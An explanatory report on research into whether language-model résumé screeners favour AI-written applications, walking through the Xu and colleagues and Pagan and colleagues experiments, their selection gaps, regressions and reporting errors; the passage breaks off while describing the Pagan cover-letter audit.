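# Do AI résumé screeners favour AI-written job applications?

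## How language models came to write and read job applications

Résumé screening is the early stage of hiring in which an employer goes through many applications and picks a few people to interview. Until recently, people wrote the applications and other people read them, often with the help of software that searched for particular words. A language model ("model" for short) is a system such as GPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek that reads and writes text. Since ChatGPT brought language models to the general public in late 2022, many applicants have used them to draft or polish résumés and cover letters, and some employers have used them to sort the applications they receive.

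Researchers have begun to ask whether models that sort job applications favour text written by a model when the candidate is the same, and have found that they often do. It is harder to establish how strong the preference is, what causes it and whether it changes who gets an interview, and the answers depend a good deal on how the researchers ran the test.

### From the applicant's draft to the screener's verdict

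An applicant can give a language model her work history and ask for a summary or a cover letter, or she can write a paragraph herself and ask the model to improve it. In either case, she may also paste in the job advertisement so that the model can tailor the text to it. This report calls the model used in these ways the writer model.

The employer receives the application in an applicant tracking system, the database in which a company stores and sorts its candidates. The software extracts the text from the file and sends it to a model, the screener, along with instructions and usually a description of the job. The screener and the writer model may well be the same product. The screener may return a score, a choice between two applications, or a ranked shortlist from a larger pool. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026),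 for example, nine models scored applications from 1 to 10, with 7 or 8 meaning a strong match. The tracking system then passes the top candidates to a recruiter.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) point out in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, which reports their experiment on résumé summaries, that mistakes at this stage have unequal consequences. If the screener passes a weak candidate, the employer wastes an interview, but if it rejects a strong one, the employer loses that candidate for good.

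Older, cruder software counted or filtered on terms the employer listed, such as "payroll" and "Excel" for a payroll clerk. An applicant who wrote that she "ran the monthly wages" got no credit for payroll. A later method turns the résumé and the advertisement into lists of numbers and measures how close the two lists are. Pagan and colleagues used it to assemble their pools of candidates, but warned that shared vocabulary can produce a false match and that the method can miss a relevant skill described in unfamiliar words.

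A language model can interpret "ran the monthly wages" because it reads the phrase in context. Xu and colleagues describe this as a more holistic reading that infers what the candidate means. The same ability means that tone, sentence structure or the order of the facts can affect the model's judgement. A keyword count ignores these, so two summaries with the same key terms get the same score, however well or badly they are written.

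### How many applicants and employers use models

The largest recent survey of applicants covers American students. Between March and May 2026, NACE, the US association of university careers offices and graduate recruiters, surveyed more than 17,000 students at 258 colleges. Of the graduating seniors, 46% said they had used AI in their job search, up from 33% in NACE's figures for the class of 2025. Among the 2025 users, 64.8% had help with a cover letter and 61.6% with a résumé, so roughly one in five of that year's seniors used AI for each.

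In British surveys, about half to two thirds of candidates say they have used AI in job applications. *AI in Job Applications 2026* (CharityJob, 2026), a survey of 3,207 candidates by a job board for the charity sector, found that 64% had used AI to help with an application, up from just under 50% a year earlier. The responses date from June 2025, according to *Almost two-thirds of charity job candidates using AI, survey finds* (Civil Society, 2026). *UK jobseekers use AI in applications, but trust humans* (Salivio, 2026) reports a lower figure of 47% from a survey of 739 UK candidates by the recruitment firm Omni RMS. In a December 2025 SurveyMonkey poll of 2,901 US adults, which asked about willingness rather than use, 37% said they would use AI to improve a résumé and 30% to generate a cover letter.

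Many of the most quotable figures come from companies that sell résumé software and have an interest in the answer. *The Resume Report 2026* (Kurtuy, 2026), written for the vendor Novoresume, reports that 42.6% of 2,000 US adults used AI when they last updated their résumé, which is close to the figure for students. Kickresume, another vendor, found that about 4% of its own users had AI write a cover letter in 2025, less than a tenth as many as used it for their résumé. At the high end, Fortune (2025) cites an industry report that three in four US job seekers polish their applications with AI.

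Research papers also cite vendor polls. Both Xu and colleagues and Pagan and colleagues use polls by ResumeBuilder, a résumé vendor, to show how common the practice is. Pagan and colleagues cite a 2023 poll for their statement that a majority of job seekers use AI, but its headline number is the share of ChatGPT users who got an interview. For employers, they cite a 2024 poll about what companies expected to do in 2025. None of this affects their experiments, but the adoption figures in the introductions of such papers deserve less trust than the results.

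Employers' use is harder to measure, because "AI in hiring" can mean anything from scheduling interviews to rejecting applicants. SHRM, the US association of human-resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 and found that 39% of respondents worked in organisations that used AI in HR and 27% in organisations that used it for recruiting. SHRM gives the sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another, and did not weight the answers. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI somewhere in HR, against 33% of those with fewer than 100. SHRM (2026), a summary of the same research, includes résumé screening and candidate matching among the common uses but gives no separate share for either. An earlier NACE survey, from 2025, found that fewer than 22% of employers used AI in recruiting.

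*8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a much higher figure, 79%. The figure comes from a poll in which Resume Genius, also a résumé vendor, asked 1,000 hiring managers whether their company used AI "somewhere in hiring or recruiting". A manager who had a chatbot draft a job advertisement could truthfully answer yes. Onrec, a recruitment trade site, gives 31%, up from 16% in 2022, but the underlying survey seems to describe the labour market of 2023.

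Official statistics put a rough upper limit on the share of EU firms that use AI résumé screeners. In 2025, 20.0% of EU enterprises used AI for any purpose, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to the European Data Portal. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that 11.8% of businesses with ten or more staff used AI to analyse written language, a category that would include résumé screening. The true share could exceed this limit because some firms may buy recruitment software without knowing that it contains a model.

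On these numbers, about half of applicants in the United States and Britain use a model at some point in applying, and a minority of employers use one to screen applications. The employer surveys also count older kinds of machine learning as "AI", so the share of employers that screen with a language model is even smaller. But the share of applications screened by a model is probably higher than the share of firms that use one, because the large employers that use AI most also receive the most applications. That volume gives them a reason to automate. Fortune, citing the New York Times, reports that applications through LinkedIn rose by more than 45% in a year, to about 11,000 a minute in June 2025, partly because of AI tools.

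### Three claims about what screeners prefer

*What if the HR department's AI prefers resumes written by AI?* (Clark, 2026) presents the worry as most newspaper readers will meet it, that AI may be biased towards AI. That phrase can mean at least three different claims, and a hypothetical candidate helps to distinguish them.

Joan Pell has kept the books at a plumbing wholesaler for eight years. Her own summary reads:

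> Bookkeeper, eight years at a plumbing wholesaler. I run payroll for 40 staff, do the VAT returns and close the books each month.

She gives her résumé to a model, which produces this:

> Detail-oriented bookkeeper with eight years' experience in wholesale distribution, including payroll for 40 employees, VAT returns and month-end close. Brings accuracy and a proactive approach to every finance function.

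Suppose a screener picks the second version. It may prefer AI-written text in general, in which case it would choose a version by any of the usual models over Joan's own. It may instead show self-preference, rating text it wrote itself more highly than other readers would. Joan would then gain most by using the same model as the employer. Or the screener may simply reward better writing. If human recruiters also find the second version clearer, and a version by a professional résumé writer would have done equally well, there is no need to suppose that the screener favours AI-written text at all.

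All three can be true together, and each calls for different evidence. A test that compares the screener's own text only with Joan's cannot distinguish self-preference from a general preference for model-written prose. It also needs a third version, written by a different model. Ruling out better writing requires an independent measure of content quality, meaning how clearly and fully a text presents a candidate, not how good the candidate is. Xu and colleagues note of their own raw numbers that a screener with no self-preference would still choose its own text more often if it wrote the better summaries.

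The difference also matters to employers. They might not mind a screener that rewards clear prose, at least for jobs that involve writing, although prose supplied by a model is little evidence of Joan's own ability. But they seem to have little reason to reward her for guessing which company's model they bought.

Comparing Joan with another applicant would not test any of this. If the screener picked a man with twelve years' experience and a model-written summary, it might have picked him for his experience. Averaging over thousands of real applicants would not solve the problem, because people who use models may, for example, be younger, more eager or worse at writing than people who don't. So the experiments hold the candidate fixed and change only the text. Xu and colleagues started with real résumés that predate the spread of language models, replaced the summary and left every other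 section alone. Pagan and colleagues gave each candidate eleven cover letters for the same job, each written by a different model.

Even then, a model can change the facts. The model's summary of Joan credits her with "a proactive approach", which she never claimed. Pagan and colleagues told their writer models not to fabricate credentials, and Xu and colleagues' statistical analysis included measures of how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé. Neither precaution guarantees that two texts contain exactly the same information.

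### A choice between two texts, or a score

The experiments use two main formats. In the first, the screener compares two texts about the same candidate and must pick the stronger one. Xu and colleagues gave it only the two summaries, without the rest of the résumé or a specific job to consider. In the second, the screener scores one application at a time. Pagan and colleagues did this with the CV alone, the letter alone and both together, repeating every assessment four times and averaging the results. The repeats agreed closely, with an average spread of no more than half a point for any screener.

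A forced choice picks up very small preferences, but it shows only how often a preference appears, not how strong it is. If a screener would always give Joan's own summary 6.9 and the model's version 7.0, the model's version would win every comparison. Scoring would show a difference of only a tenth of a point, which might never affect whether she gets an interview. Scoring is also closer to what an employer does, since a recruiter rarely receives two versions of the same person's application. However, scores from different screeners aren't directly comparable. In Pagan and colleagues' test with both documents, the better-matched candidates averaged 4.83 across all screeners but 7.10 from GPT-4o-mini, so the researchers compared each score with that screener's other scores.

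The order of two texts can distort a choice between them, because models sometimes favour the first or the second regardless of content. Suppose a screener has no preference between the content of Joan's two summaries but picks the first one shown 60 times in 100. If the model's version always comes first, it wins 60% of the time, and the experiment shows a preference that does not exist. If the order is randomised, the model's version comes first in half the trials and wins 60% of those and 40% of the rest, which averages to 50%. Xu and colleagues randomised the order. Randomising removes the distortion on average, but researchers have to show every pair in both orders to find out which individual choices depended on position. Scoring each application separately avoids the problem.

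Length affects both formats, because models acting as judges tend to favour longer answers. A wordy writer model could therefore win on length alone. Xu and colleagues told the models to keep their summaries between 32 and 84 words, the range that covers the middle half of the human summaries. They left the human summaries unchanged, at 3 to 1,216 words. The limit allowed a fairer comparison between models, but some human summaries were still far shorter or longer than the model summaries they were compared with, so the researchers had to adjust for word count afterwards. Models also don't always write to the length requested. Pagan and colleagues asked for letters of 350 to 400 words, but the averages ranged from 288 for DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, to 370 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the nine screeners scored the letters one at a time, all of them gave longer letters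 higher scores, even after the researchers had allowed for the other features of style they measured.

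## Choosing between a human-written and a model-written résumé summary

Joan's screener has to choose between a summary she wrote and one a model wrote about her. Xu and colleagues gave nine models this choice for 2,245 real candidates, and most of the models picked their own version almost every time. The researchers report this result in an unusual unit, which makes it easy to misquote. It is also harder to interpret than it looks, because the models' summaries often contained facts that the candidates had left out of their own.

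### How the experiment worked

The résumés come from a public dataset of 2,484 anonymous résumés from LiveCareer, a résumé-building website. They were written by job seekers in 24 occupational categories, including teachers, chefs and engineers. Removing the résumés that had no summary left 2,245.

The summary is the short paragraph in which candidates describe their experience, strengths and aims. Xu and colleagues replaced only this part because it gives the writer the most freedom. The other sections are mostly facts that an employer can check, and a model rewriting them might have changed a date or invented a duty. The drawback is that the experiment does not show what would happen if a model had written the whole résumé.

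Each model received the résumé without the human summary and wrote a new summary from the remaining work history, education and skills. The prompt asked for a single sentence and gave a rounded word limit of between 30 and 80. GPT-4o-mini usually wrote about three sentences instead, but it kept to the length, with summaries of 49 to 79 words. The human summaries averaged 71 words, though half had 50 or fewer.

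Three of the nine models came from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-turbo) and three from Meta's Llama family. The others were DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-2.5-72B and Mistral-7B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. The Llama models ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, which let the researchers see whether size made a difference.

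Each model then acted as the screener and compared its own summary with the human one for every candidate, for about 20,000 choices in all. The prompt described the two texts as "two candidate resumes for a job position" and told the screener to choose the stronger one based on relevance, skills and experience. The screener could answer only "A" or "B".

According to the later version of the paper by Xu and colleagues, the screener compared only the résumé summaries. The 2025 conference version doesn't specify this and refers to résumés throughout its description of the comparison, so readers could easily think the screener saw two complete résumés.

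The wording of the prompt affects what the choices mean. It implied that the two summaries described different people, when both described the same person. If one of Joan's summaries mentions VAT returns and the other doesn't, a reader who thinks they describe two bookkeepers will reasonably conclude that only one of them does VAT returns. The request to judge relevance is also odd, because the prompt didn't specify a job.

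This part of the experiment also has no third version written by a different model, so it can't distinguish a model's preference for its own writing from a general preference for AI-written text. Xu and colleagues still call the result self-preference, though their separate comparisons between models gave mixed results.

### The selection gap

Xu and colleagues report a difference between two rates. The selection gap is the share of pairs in which the screener picks its own text minus the share in which it picks the other text. Because the screener must pick one of the two, the second share is whatever the first leaves over. If $p$ is the share of pairs in which the screener picks its own text, then

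$$\text{selection gap} = p - (1-p) = 2p - 1.$$

The gap is zero for a screener with no preference, 100 points for one that always picks its own text, and minus 100 points for one that always picks the human-written text.

In the 2025 version by Xu and colleagues, eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries over human-written ones, by between 26 and 98 percentage points. GPT-4o had the largest gap, picking its own summary in 98.8% of pairs and the human summary in 1.2%. The other five large or commercial models picked their own in 96.5% to 98.1% of pairs, Mistral-7B in 78.5% and Llama-3.2-3B in 63.0%. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, picked its own summary in 48.4% of pairs, which is too close to half to count as a preference either way with 2,245 pairs.

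The order of the texts cannot explain these results. Because the order was random, GPT-4o would have picked the human summary in about half of any choices it made by position alone. It picked the human summary about 1.2% of the time, so position could have determined at most about 2.4% of its choices.

Xu and colleagues use the wrong unit at one point, writing that the models are between 26% and 98% "more likely" to select their own résumé than a human one. These figures are gaps in percentage points. With a gap of 26 points, the screener picks its own text 63 times out of 100 and the human's 37 times, so its own text is 70% more likely to win. At the high end of the range, GPT-4o was about 80 times as likely to pick its own summary as the human one.

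### Allowing for better writing

The 98-point gap might exist only because GPT-4o writes better summaries than most job seekers. To allow for this, Xu and colleagues measured each summary in two ways and checked how much of the preference remained after controlling for both measurements.

They ran the text through LIWC, a program that counts words of different kinds. It also measures features such as sentence length, the share of long words and the use of pronouns and commas, and scores the text for qualities such as confidence and emotional tone. They then used four standard scores (BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore) to measure how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé in wording or meaning. The researchers kept only the most informative of these measures to avoid fitting the statistics to chance patterns in the data.

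The measurements went into a conditional logit, a regression for choices between alternatives. For a screener comparing its own summary with a human one, it amounts to

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{own})}{P(\text{human})} = \beta_1 + \beta_2^{\top}\Delta\phi + \beta_3^{\top}\Delta\psi.$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the screener picks its own text. $\Delta\phi$ is the set of differences between the two summaries on the LIWC measures, and $\Delta\psi$ is the set of differences on the four matching scores. The regression estimates how much weight the screener gives to each difference. Anything the two summaries share, such as the candidate's real ability, cancels out.

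If Joan's summary and GPT-4o's summary of her scored the same on every measure, both sets of differences would be zero, and the coefficient $\beta_1$ alone would give the odds that GPT-4o picked its own.

For GPT-4o the later version gives a $\beta_1$ of 2.305. Raising $e$ to that power gives about 10, so the odds are ten to one. Ten to one is a probability of 10 in 11, or about 91%, which leaves 9% for the human summary. The adjusted selection gap is the difference between the two:

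$$\frac{e^{2.305}}{1+e^{2.305}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{2.305}} \approx 0.909 - 0.091 = 0.818.$$

That is the paper's figure of 82 points, and it means about 91 picks in 100.

The gaps of 67 to 82 points that Xu and colleagues found for the larger models mean that those models picked their own text between 83 and 91 times in 100. Many readers will take a gap of 82 points to mean 82 picks in 100, as Pagan and colleagues do in their account of the experiment, where they write that screeners favour their own résumés "67–82% of the time". The error is most misleading when the gap is small. Mistral-7B has an adjusted gap of 28 points, which means that it picks its own text 64 times in 100. A reader who took the gap to mean 28 picks in 100 would conclude that it strongly prefers human writing.

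The table gives the results for all nine models. The pick rates come from the 2025 version, and the adjusted gaps are calculated from the coefficients in the later version. The last column shows results from a second test, in which the models only revised the candidate's own summary.

| Screener | Picks its own new summary (%) | Selection gap (points) | Adjusted gap, new summary (points) | Adjusted gap, revised summary (points) |
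|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.8 | 98 | 82 | 49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.1 | 96 | 79 | 69 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 98.0 | 96 | 78 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.8 | 96 | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.8 | 94 | 68 | 54 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 93 | 67 | 63 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.5 | 57 | 28 | 26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.0 | 26 | 12 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48.4 | −3 | −1 | −6 |

Adjusting for measurable differences in the writing reduces the odds that GPT-4o picks its own summary from about 82:1 to 10:1. This lowers the number of picks in 100 only from 99 to 91, because when a rate is close to 100%, even a large change in odds changes the percentage only slightly. On these estimates, the measurable differences account for a good part of the preference, but a strong preference remains.

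The estimates for the larger models, however, rest on the few pairs in which they picked the human summary. GPT-4o did so in only about 27 of the 2,245 pairs, and even GPT-4-turbo did so in fewer than 80. The regression uses these cases to estimate how each screener would choose if the two summaries were equal on every measure. If few pairs were close to equal, that estimate depends heavily on whether the regression's formula is correct.

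### Why the small models showed so little preference

Xu and colleagues observe that the preference grows with model size. Among the Llama models, the pick rate rises from 48.4% at 1 billion parameters to 63.0% at 3 billion and 98.1% at 70 billion. The researchers suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to stylistic features that resemble their own.

A small model may show no preference simply because it is bad at the task. In the regression, the measured features and authorship together predicted GPT-4o's choices with a score of 0.915 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.005 for Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model. Almost nothing the researchers measured was related to Llama's choices, so it seems to have been picking almost at random rather than judging fairly.

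The small models also wrote their own summaries, which were probably worse than those of the large models. For one candidate, Llama-3.2-1B wrote of "results-driven solutions that exceed expectations" but mentioned neither the candidate's degree nor their second language. A lower pick rate might therefore reflect worse writing, poorer judgement or less favouritism. Separating these explanations would have required showing all nine screeners the same pairs of summaries. The pattern fits larger models being more biased towards their own style, but it fits about as well with larger models being better at recognising good writing.

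### Facts that the candidates left out

Both summaries describe the same person, but the models wrote theirs from the full work history, which the screener never saw, so the summaries could present very different facts.

Xu and colleagues print an example of how different the human and model summaries can be. The human summary is by someone looking for a customer service job, who claims a friendly and outgoing attitude, an analytical mind and a knack for resolving complex network problems. It includes no employer, qualification or number. GPT-4o's summary of the same person includes a degree in African American Studies from Ohio State University, fluency in English and Twi, proficiency in Microsoft Office and jobs as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. Summaries from seven of the nine models include the degree, the second language or both.

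The models could take all of these details from the résumé. The candidate had no reason to repeat them in the summary, because a real résumé lists the degree under education, a few lines below, where a recruiter would see it whoever wrote the summary. But the experiment showed the screener only the summaries, so a candidate who left the degree out appeared not to have one. If the two summaries seem to describe different people, it is reasonable to prefer the person with the degree.

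Of the summaries that GPT-4o-mini wrote, 49% contain a number, compared with 37% of the human-written ones, which suggests that the example is not unusual. The difference is modest, though, and a number is only a rough sign of specific detail.

The missing job description may have widened the gap further. The human summary in the example addresses employers in customer service, while the models' versions cover everything the person has done, including church activities. An employer hiring for a help desk might well find the candidate's own version more relevant. Without a job description, a screener has more grounds for choosing a broad summary than a focused one. The experiment doesn't show how much difference a job description would have made.

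Some of the human-written summaries were also flawed. In a bank teller's résumé that the researchers reproduce, the summary includes a line about gaining experience "within the chosen work", followed by a stray space and a full stop, as if a word had dropped out. The most recent job on that résumé ended in June 2014, so some of the human writing in the dataset may be more than ten years old, and people who write their own summaries today may write differently.

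Extra facts probably do not fully explain why models prefer their own summaries. Llama-3.3-70B picked its own summaries 98.1% of the time, yet its summary of the customer service candidate was general. It described a "results-driven and organized professional" with experience in teaching, customer service and administration, and left out the degree and the languages. If it usually writes this way, extra detail does not explain its preference, but one example is not enough to show that it does.

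### What the quality controls can miss

In principle, the adjusted gap should deal with some of these problems. A summary that repeats facts from the résumé will tend to score higher on the four matching scores, so the regression can attribute part of the preference to the closer match. But the scores measure similarity, which is a poor guide to importance. A summary that repeats a phrase about balancing a cash drawer may match the résumé as closely as one that repeats the name of a degree, although the degree could matter far more to an employer.

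The LIWC measures have a similar limit. They can detect short sentences and a confident tone, but not whether a summary is persuasive or puts the most impressive fact first. If GPT-4o's summaries are better in ways that none of the measures capture, the adjusted gap will overstate favouritism because it will include that difference in quality.

The controls can also make the gap too small. Suppose that GPT-4o uses long words and avoids "I" when it writes, and favours summaries that do the same when it screens. The regression will attribute its choices to the words and pronouns, which makes $\beta_1$ smaller. Joan, who writes "I run payroll", would still lose because she does not write like the screener. The regression treats all such features as quality, but whether they are quality or a model's house style is a matter of judgement.

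The 82-point figure measures how much GPT-4o favours its own text after one particular set of adjustments. Another reasonable set would give a different number, which could be higher or lower.

### When the model only revises the candidate's words

In a second test, Xu and colleagues avoided much of the problem with missing facts by having each model improve the wording of the human summary rather than write a new one from the rest of the résumé. They instructed each model to keep every claim, add no skills or achievements, preserve all names, dates and numbers, and stay close to the original length and structure. The screener then chose between the original and the revised version.

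This is also closer to what many applicants do. Joan might well write a few lines and ask a model to tidy them up.

The researchers again give an example, a summary by someone with over 20 years in customer service that begins "Dedicated, Driven, and Dynamic". GPT-4o keeps all three adjectives, adds "professional" and smooths the wording of the rest. Qwen-2.5-72B changes even less. Both versions keep the applicant's 20 years of experience, strengths and way with clients, and neither adds a degree or language for a screener to notice.

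Most of the models still preferred the text they had worked on. Xu and colleagues report that the gap shrank but still exceeded 90 points for some models. They must mean the unadjusted gap, since the coefficients imply adjusted gaps of no more than 69 points. GPT-4o's coefficient fell from 2.305 to 1.065. Calculated as before, its adjusted gap is about 49 points, which means it would pick the text it had worked on about 74 times in 100.

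The fall was more than 30 points for both GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B, but only about 4 for GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o had the strongest preference when it wrote its summaries from scratch but ranked fifth when it revised existing ones, while Llama-3.3-70B moved up to first. The adjusted gap, averaged over the six larger models, fell from about 74 points to about 58, so more than three quarters of it remained.

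Either of two changes could have shrunk the preference in the revision test. The model had little new information to add, and a lightly revised summary resembles the original in wording and structure, which gives a screener less to choose between. The test does show that a sizeable preference can survive without much new information.

Some models added claims that were not in the original, despite the instructions. Llama-3.2-1B credited the customer service candidate with "driving business growth", and Llama-3.2-3B described their approach to managing people and processes as "strategic". Yet these two models gained least from their own revisions. Llama-3.2-3B's adjusted gap was 3 points, and Llama-3.2-1B slightly favoured the human version. Inflating a summary's claims will not help if those claims have little effect on a screener this weak.

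The revision test cannot rule out the simplest explanation, that the revised summaries were better. The researchers had asked the models to make the text clearer and more polished, and a screener that picks the clearer of two texts is working as intended. The regression partly controls for quality, using the same proxies as before. To settle the question, readers other than the screener would need to compare each original with its revision and say which they preferred.

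Still, the second test's numbers are more useful for most purposes, because it compares two ways of saying nearly the same thing. The first test compares a candidate's own paragraph with a new summary of the candidate's career, and the screener never sees the career history itself. The last column of the table is the relevant one for an applicant deciding whether to let a model polish her own summary, though she may not know which model the employer uses.

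### Why the published range keeps changing

The headline result of this experiment differs between published versions. Xu and colleagues' abstract, published in October 2025 in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society, gives a range of 68% to 92% but does not show how they arrived at it. Their longer 2025 conference version gives 68% to 88%, and the later version gives 67% to 82%.

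The screeners' choices do not seem to have changed between versions, since the pick rates in the 2025 version produce the same unadjusted gaps, from 26 to 98 points, that the later version reports. But the regression changed. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o had a coefficient of 2.709, which works out to 94% for its own summary and 6% for the human one, and a footnote gives the difference as 88 points. The later coefficient of 2.305 lowers this to 82 points. The lower end of the range, for GPT-4-turbo, moved only from 68 to 67.

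The adjusted gap depends on which controls the regression includes. For the same choices by the same model, one version of the regression gave a gap of 88 points and another gave 82. Both figures describe a very strong preference, so the difference matters little for most readers.

In the later regression, Xu and colleagues also give $\beta_1$ for Llama-3.2-1B an oddly small standard error, or margin of uncertainty, of 0.030. With 2,245 pairs in an ordinary regression of this kind, the standard error for a yes-or-no variable cannot be below about 0.042. The 2025 version gave 0.045, which is possible. Perhaps the researchers counted each pair twice, or rescaled the variable that records who wrote the text. Double counting would make the results look more certain than they are but would not change the gaps. If they divided the variable by its standard deviation, the coefficients would need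 converting back before being turned into points, and the adjusted gaps would be larger than the published ones. None of this affects the pick rates, which are the most reliable numbers in the paper.

### Whether newer models would do the same

All nine models were current around 2024, and employers who buy screening software now will mostly get newer ones. Xu and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that the practice they study, using the same kind of system to write and judge résumés, is a structural feature of hiring that will outlast any particular model.

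Applicants and employers may well go on using the same models, so the question is still worth asking, but the strength of the preference depends on which models they use. Even among these nine, the unadjusted gap ranges from slightly below zero to 98 points. The trend with size gives some reason to expect newer and more capable models to favour their own summaries too, although developers may since have changed how their models judge text.

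Pagan and colleagues tested several newer screeners in 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and both experiments included GPT-4o-mini. Models wrote all of the cover letters in their study, so it can show whether a current screener prefers one model's prose to another's, but not whether that screener would still pass over a paragraph Joan had written herself.

The original comparison would be easy to repeat with current models, since the résumés are public and the paper prints its prompts. A repeat could also fix the design's main weaknesses by naming a job, letting the screener read the rest of the résumé and adding a third summary by a different model. A degree that the candidate had left out of her summary would then no longer look like one she didn't have, because the screener could see it elsewhere in the résumé.

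## Choosing between applications written by different models

Screeners nearly always choose a model's version over a paragraph like Joan's, but she may never submit her own. If every applicant uses a model, the screener has no human-written text to reject, but it may still prefer one model's writing to another's. Xu and colleagues tested this by having three models choose between their own résumé summaries and each other's. Pagan and colleagues had nine models score cover letters by eleven writers. The preferences they found are generally weaker than the preference for AI-written over human-written text. Screeners also share many of these preferences, so a model sometimes ranks a competitor's work above its own.

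### Three models judge each other's summaries

Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, which come from three different companies. For all 2,245 résumés, each model compared its own new summary of the candidate with one by another model. Both models wrote from the full work history, so neither summary was at a disadvantage from the candidates' habit of leaving out their degrees, though the models could still mention different facts.

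The table shows the gap for each pairing. A negative gap means the screener favoured the rival's text. The adjusted gaps are again calculated from the regression coefficients.

| Screener | Rival writer | Selection gap, new summary (points) | Adjusted gap, new summary (points) | Adjusted gap, revised summary (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 28 | 12 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.3-70B | 69 | 16 | 8 |
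| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39 | −18 | −21 |
| GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | 45 | 5 | −25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o | 2 | −3 | 33 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 | −7 | 2 | 6 |

With new summaries, DeepSeek-V3 picked its own over Llama's about 85% of the time and over GPT-4o's 64% of the time. GPT-4o also picked its own summaries over Llama's more often than not, but it picked DeepSeek-V3's over its own about 70% of the time. Llama picked its own about half the time against each of the other two models.

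DeepSeek-V3 chose its own summaries 64 times in 100, and GPT-4o, judging the same pairs, chose them 70 times in 100. Since GPT-4o chose them at least as often, this pairing shows no self-preference by DeepSeek-V3. Both models seem to rate DeepSeek-V3's summaries as better.

The pairings with Llama are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own summary over Llama's 85 times in 100, while Llama chose DeepSeek-V3's only 53 times in 100. DeepSeek-V3 may be favouring itself, or Llama may be bad at telling the two apart. Almost nothing the researchers measured helped predict Llama's choices between models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the regression scored 0.004 when the alternative was GPT-4o's summary and 0.010 when it was DeepSeek-V3's, compared with 0.892 when it was a human-written one. Llama can evidently tell a model's summary from a job seeker's, but it showed no consistent preference between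 models. It may have picked by position whenever two summaries looked alike, which would also produce an even split.

### Where the three checks disagree

After adjustment for the measured features of the writing, DeepSeek-V3's preference for its own summaries over Llama's falls from 69 points to 16. GPT-4o's preference for its own summaries over Llama's falls from 45 points to 5, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Only DeepSeek-V3 still clearly prefers its own summaries, and GPT-4o still favours DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own by 18 points.

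Several of these regressions have impossibly small standard errors, like the one for Llama-3.2-1B. If the cause is a rescaled variable, the true adjusted gaps could be almost twice as large as those in the table, but their signs would stay the same.

The results differ in the revision test, where each model polished the candidate's own summary. DeepSeek-V3 again favours its own text over that of both other models, but the largest gap is now Llama's 33-point preference for its own revisions over GPT-4o's. GPT-4o prefers Llama's revisions to its own by 25 points, and it still prefers DeepSeek-V3's to its own as well.

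One possible reason is that GPT-4o revises lightly. In the customer service example, GPT-4o kept the candidate's three adjectives, while Llama opened with "Results-driven professional" and rewrote most of the rest. Screeners may prefer the more thorough rewrite, whichever model produced it, though one example can't establish that. Whatever the reason, how the models rank depends on the task. GPT-4o beat Llama in the main test, but Llama is the better choice for an applicant who wants her own paragraph polished.

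Xu and colleagues also compared the screeners' choices with human judgements. They recruited 18 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and gave each 30 pairs of summaries. Half of these readers compared one model's summaries with another's, with three readers per pairing. The researchers then measured how often the screener agreed with the readers when they preferred its own summary, and how often it agreed when they preferred the rival's. If those rates were 60% and 47%, for example, the screener would have a self-preference of 13 percentage points.

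Measured with the human labels, Llama had a self-preference of about that size against GPT-4o. This agrees with the revision test but not with the regression, which had found none. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o had no significant self-preference by this measure, although the regression had found some in DeepSeek-V3.

There are too few labels to decide the matter. The paper gives a 95% interval of 12.4 to 13.4 points for Llama's self-preference, but with at most 90 labelled pairs the margin of error should be roughly 20 points either way. The published interval may describe the average of the 10,000 random resamples that the researchers drew from their data, which can be very precise even when the data are not.

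Xu and colleagues write in the abstract of their conference version that models consistently prefer their own résumés to those written by humans "or by alternative models". The claim about human-written résumés is well supported, but the claim about other models is too strong, because GPT-4o preferred a competitor's summaries in both tests and Llama preferred its own in only some of the analyses.

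### An audit with eleven writers and nine screeners

Three models make only three pairings, and only one or two other models evaluate each text. Pagan and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, in which eight other screeners evaluated every letter that a screener wrote. When a model favours its own letters, this design makes it possible to check whether other models favour them too.

They took their CVs from the same public collection as Xu and colleagues and paired them with ten real job advertisements, for jobs including primary school teacher, accountant, construction planner and chief financial officer. For each job, they selected fifty candidates whose CVs resembled the advertisement and split them into better-matched and worse-matched halves. They included only people with at least some relevant background because early test runs had shown that screeners easily reject irrelevant CVs.

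Eleven models then each wrote a letter for every candidate, 5,500 in total. Nine were commercial models accessed over the internet: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, are small enough to run on a laptop for free. The prompt told each model to act as a career coach and included the CV and the job advertisement. Every letter ended "Sincerely, Alexis", so the name did not indicate the candidate's gender.

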